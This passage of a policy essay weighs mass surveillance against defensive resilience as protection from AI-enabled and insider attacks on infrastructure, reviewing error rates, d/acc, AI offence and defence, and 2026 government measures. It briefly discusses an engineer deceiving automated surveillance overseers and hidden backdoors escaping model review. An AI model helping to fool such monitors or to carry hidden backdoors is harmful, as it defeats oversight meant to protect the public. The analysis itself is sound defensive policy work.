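Any test for dangerous people makes mistakes, and these matter more when such people are rare. Suppose that a fraction b of the population are plotters, that the system flags a fraction s of them, and that it wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else. The probability that a flagged person is a plotter is

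bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Suppose b is one in a million, Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual, and the system is right 99 per cent of the time about both plotters and innocent people. In a world of eight billion, it would flag 7,920 of the 8,000 plotters and about 80 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a plotter.

Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To keep to that ratio, a surveillance system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000, which would still mean jailing some 800,000 innocent people. Two checks in a row that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent people would meet that limit if their errors were independent. But both checks might flag the same innocent people, such as crime novelists and researchers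 who study explosives.

The system would also miss 80 plotters. That might be tolerable if each could destroy only one building, but not if any one of them could bring down a civilization. The police could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for suspicion, but that would add to the millions of false alarms.

A company that monitors only the people who control its machines can handle false alarms more easily. With the same error rates and 1,000 staff, each round of checks would wrongly flag about ten people. A flagged employee is no more likely to be guilty than someone flagged under wider monitoring, but the company can talk to ten people without jailing anyone. If errors were independent from month to month, monthly checks would flag about 11 per cent of innocent staff at least once a year. Employees who feared this might hide a debt or, as Lubitz did, an illness, which would deprive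 the company of the information it most needed.

### A system worth capturing

Even an accurate surveillance system could do great harm in the wrong hands. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots survive rebellions, and that people who know they are being recorded may become bland and afraid to hold unpopular views. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology took hold in it, no other country would be free to show that something else worked better.

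The single-actor claim also applies to the surveillance system, which would be automated and reach everyone through a shared supplier and update channel. A person who could alter its software might hide their own preparations and have it report the people most likely to stop them. Bostrom imagines AI and human overseers who watch the officers, but an engineer who maintains the overseers' software could deceive them too.

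Smaller surveillance systems have already failed in this way. In 2004 and 2005, somebody used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network to tap the phones of more than 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, copied a large collection of its secret documents. The agency did not stop him, although few organisations were better equipped to watch people.

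### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different response, "defensive acceleration" or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Society would speed up the development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, air filters and secure computers. Buterin argues that freedom does better where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. He fears that a central authority built to prevent catastrophe could become a permanent tyranny.

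The best argument for this programme is that a protected society does not have to find the attacker. A waterworks that people can run by hand withstands a hostile employee, a foreign state and a faulty update equally well. In the earlier model's main example, the yearly risk was 9.5 per cent, and an attempt succeeded only if four conditions held. If better protection halved the probability of each condition, the success rate would fall to a sixteenth of its previous level and the yearly risk to about 0.6 per cent. Surveillance would have to stop about 94 per cent of attempts to reduce the risk as much.

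Protection also helps against accidents, which happen far more often than attacks, while a hunt for plotters may not. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares countries by their gains from AI minus their losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound, and that a well-prepared country could overtake the one that first built the best AI. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, RAND (2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also calls for faster work on technologies that help society recover from disruption by AI.

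In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), the retired US Army officer George Franco points out that American regions hit by a disaster have always received help from other regions. An AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once, so he wants communities to keep their own stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine, and households to have batteries and solar panels. He also recommends that essential services plan three backups, as the army does for its communications.

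RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes that governments pay for training places, keep experienced workers from leaving, and maintain a reserve of people who requalify periodically and take part in drills. As a precedent for what happens without such a reserve, it cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which put 24 million Americans out of work. States had to call programmers out of retirement because their unemployment systems ran on COBOL, a language few younger people had learned.

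The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, which is about how long a town's stored water lasts.

### More hands on dangerous tools

The main objection to dispersing control is that it could give dangerous tools to more people. Franco reports that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding and exploiting software flaws. If one in a million people would misuse such a tool, giving it to ten million people instead of ten thousand raises the expected number of misusers from 0.01 to 10.

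This objection applies to dispersing the means of attack, but a society could disperse its infrastructure without dispersing those means. If a thousand towns ran their waterworks on different software, an employee of one supplier could not disable them all. However, the small waterworks would probably have weak security, and an attacker with an AI that finds flaws in any software might break into hundreds of them.

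Buterin does not rely on dispersal alone. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he accepted that protective technology might arrive too late if superintelligent AI came soon. He proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that was not enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need permission every week from three international bodies, and permission would apply to all of these chips or none. This emergency stop would put much of the world's computing under central control, shared among the three bodies.

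### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Supporters of surveillance have to assume that AI helps attackers more than defenders and that protective technology will not catch up. They also have to assume that AI can recognise an attacker's preparations, which would itself help defenders. Supporters of dispersed control have to assume that all defenders, including the poorest water utilities, can keep up with attackers.

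The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. ARI reports Anthropic's claim that its AI model Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws, though contractors were still checking the reports. A year earlier, AI models were finding a few or a few dozen. Attackers and defenders can both use such a model, so the outcome depends on who uses it first and who installs the repairs. Suppose a model can find 95 of the 100 flaws in a pump controller. If the manufacturer runs the model first and every customer installs the repairs, an attacker with the same model finds nothing new. If a tenth of customers don't install them, the attacker can use all 95 flaws against those customers.

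Many infrastructure operators will be in that tenth. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Simonovich expects many companies to stop supporting their older products, which would leave operators with software that nobody repairs. The Institute for Security and Technology considers small utilities unlikely to deploy AI-powered defences and suggests that a utility may have to disconnect systems it cannot protect.

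AI agents mostly make attackers faster, according to an alert that the US cyber security agency CISA issued on 30 November 2026. CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used agents against government bodies and infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA's finding that the agents let attackers target more organisations faster, but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit. The usual defences should therefore still work where people have put them in place. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, which gives a human defender little time.

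According to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, AI helps attackers more than defenders overall, but it has also made infrastructure much cheaper to defend. The article recommends that operators and AI developers test power stations and grids with the most advanced models before an enemy does. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes that experts meet every four to six weeks to turn the latest results into guidance for operators. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund work by those least able to afford it, including local utilities and the volunteers who write open-source software.

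Almost all of this concerns outsiders who need a flaw to get in. An insider already has permission, so repairing every flaw in the software would not stop someone like Lu. Defenders would need AI to recognise harmful changes made by authorised people, and there is much less evidence that it can do this.

### What governments had done by December 2026

#### The American rule on connected vehicles

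In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce banned certain Chinese and Russian technology from passenger cars. The rule covers software that drives a car automatically or connects it to outside networks from the 2027 model year, and connection hardware from the 2030 model year. The department said a foreign adversary could use the technology to collect sensitive data or manipulate cars remotely. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that in an extreme case an adversary could shut down all its cars in the United States at once and block the roads.

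This is the danger Vivek and colleagues modelled in Manhattan, but the rule addresses it only when the supplier is Chinese or Russian. An American engineer at an American carmaker could reach just as many cars. The rule was relatively easy to adopt because few Chinese cars were on American roads.

#### European duties

The European Union's directive on critical entities gave member states until July 2026 to list the organisations that provide essential services such as energy, water, transport and health. These organisations must assess their risks, take measures to keep services running, and report serious incidents within 24 hours. Most duties start ten months after a government notifies an organisation, so many will not have to comply until 2027.

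The directive lists the misuse of access by employees and contractors as a growing concern. It lets organisations request background checks, including criminal records, on people in sensitive jobs. But an employer would have learned little about Lubitz from his clean record, and Lu had worked at his company for more than ten years before he attacked it.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. An accompanying voluntary code of practice includes measures against insiders who might steal or misuse a model. The act also sets rules for AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but these do not apply yet.

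#### American orders and proposals

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. According to Franco, it includes a voluntary 30-day government review of the most advanced models before release, and a clearing house under the Treasury that coordinates the search for software flaws. The review might catch a dangerous ability, but probably not a well-hidden backdoor, and companies can decline it.

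ARI wants the president to go further and designate AI as critical infrastructure. American law reserves that term for systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. CISA has proposed four tests for adding a sector:

- Its parts must serve common functions.
- Its disruption must be debilitating.
- Existing rules must fail to manage the risk.
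- The sector must benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

ARI believes AI qualifies for the designation, which would let the government choose a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector and develop security standards for it. ARI also asks Congress to give the executive branch the power to set minimum security requirements.

The government has not designated AI as critical infrastructure. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* argues that it should, but warns against using the designation as a "regulatory hammer" that slows AI adoption. The article also suggests that organisations may soon have to recover from attacks 20 times a day.

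Infrastructure companies and their suppliers have also made proposals. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations after discussions with nearly 70 participants. The IT Nerd reports that they include more money for poorly funded operators and protection for old equipment that nobody can update.

Congress may act after the new members take their seats in January 2027. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* quotes Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic House staffer, as saying that recent failures had put members under pressure to respond, including a nationwide halt to air traffic that the transportation secretary blamed on a badly configured router. Bergin expected the incoming Democratic majority to try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and to speed up hiring of cyber security staff.

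#### The Carnegie report

*Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, covers AI in American power, water, transport and communications. Pendleton and colleagues recommend holding AI in these sectors to the standards and practices that engineers already use to make new technology resilient. Their advice is for federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies, and they think much of it would suit other countries.

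Their most urgent recommendation is that operators build in resilience now. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern with AI, but with more at stake, because people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse course as machines replace workers. They argue that the industry can afford these measures because companies are investing so heavily in AI.

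They also point out that AI helps to run the power grid, while data centres need power, water and communications to run AI. Mutual dependence of this kind made the networks in Buldyrev and colleagues' model collapse suddenly. An operator who follows the report's advice would have to check that the grid can restart without the AI it powers.

### Measures that would stop an insider

Franco proposes the most direct measures against malicious insiders. People who control AI capable of catastrophic harm would undergo detailed background investigations and psychological screening, as soldiers with access to sensitive systems do. Employers would keep watching for events such as bankruptcy, arrest or mental breakdown, and two trusted people would have to approve the most sensitive uses. He is mainly concerned with people who use powerful AI models, but the same rules could cover engineers who send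 updates to millions of machines.

The entries in this table are rough judgements:

| Measure | Malicious insider | Foreign state | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese and Russian car technology | Only at a banned supplier | Yes | No |
| EU duties for critical entities | Partly, through background checks | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for providers of the most capable AI models | Partly | Yes | Partly |
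| Voluntary American review of new models | Hardly | Partly | Partly |
| Designation of AI as critical infrastructure | Only if the standards cover insiders | Yes | Partly |
| Screening and two-person approval | Yes | Only if the state recruits staff | Partly |
| Trained reserves and stockpiles | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Governments find it easier to act against foreign suppliers than against trusted employees at home. A ban on Chinese software deprives domestic carmakers of some cheap parts, but rules about insiders would slow down engineers at those companies and intrude on their private lives. The connected-vehicle rule does not require a second person at an American carmaker to approve an update before it goes to every car the company has sold.
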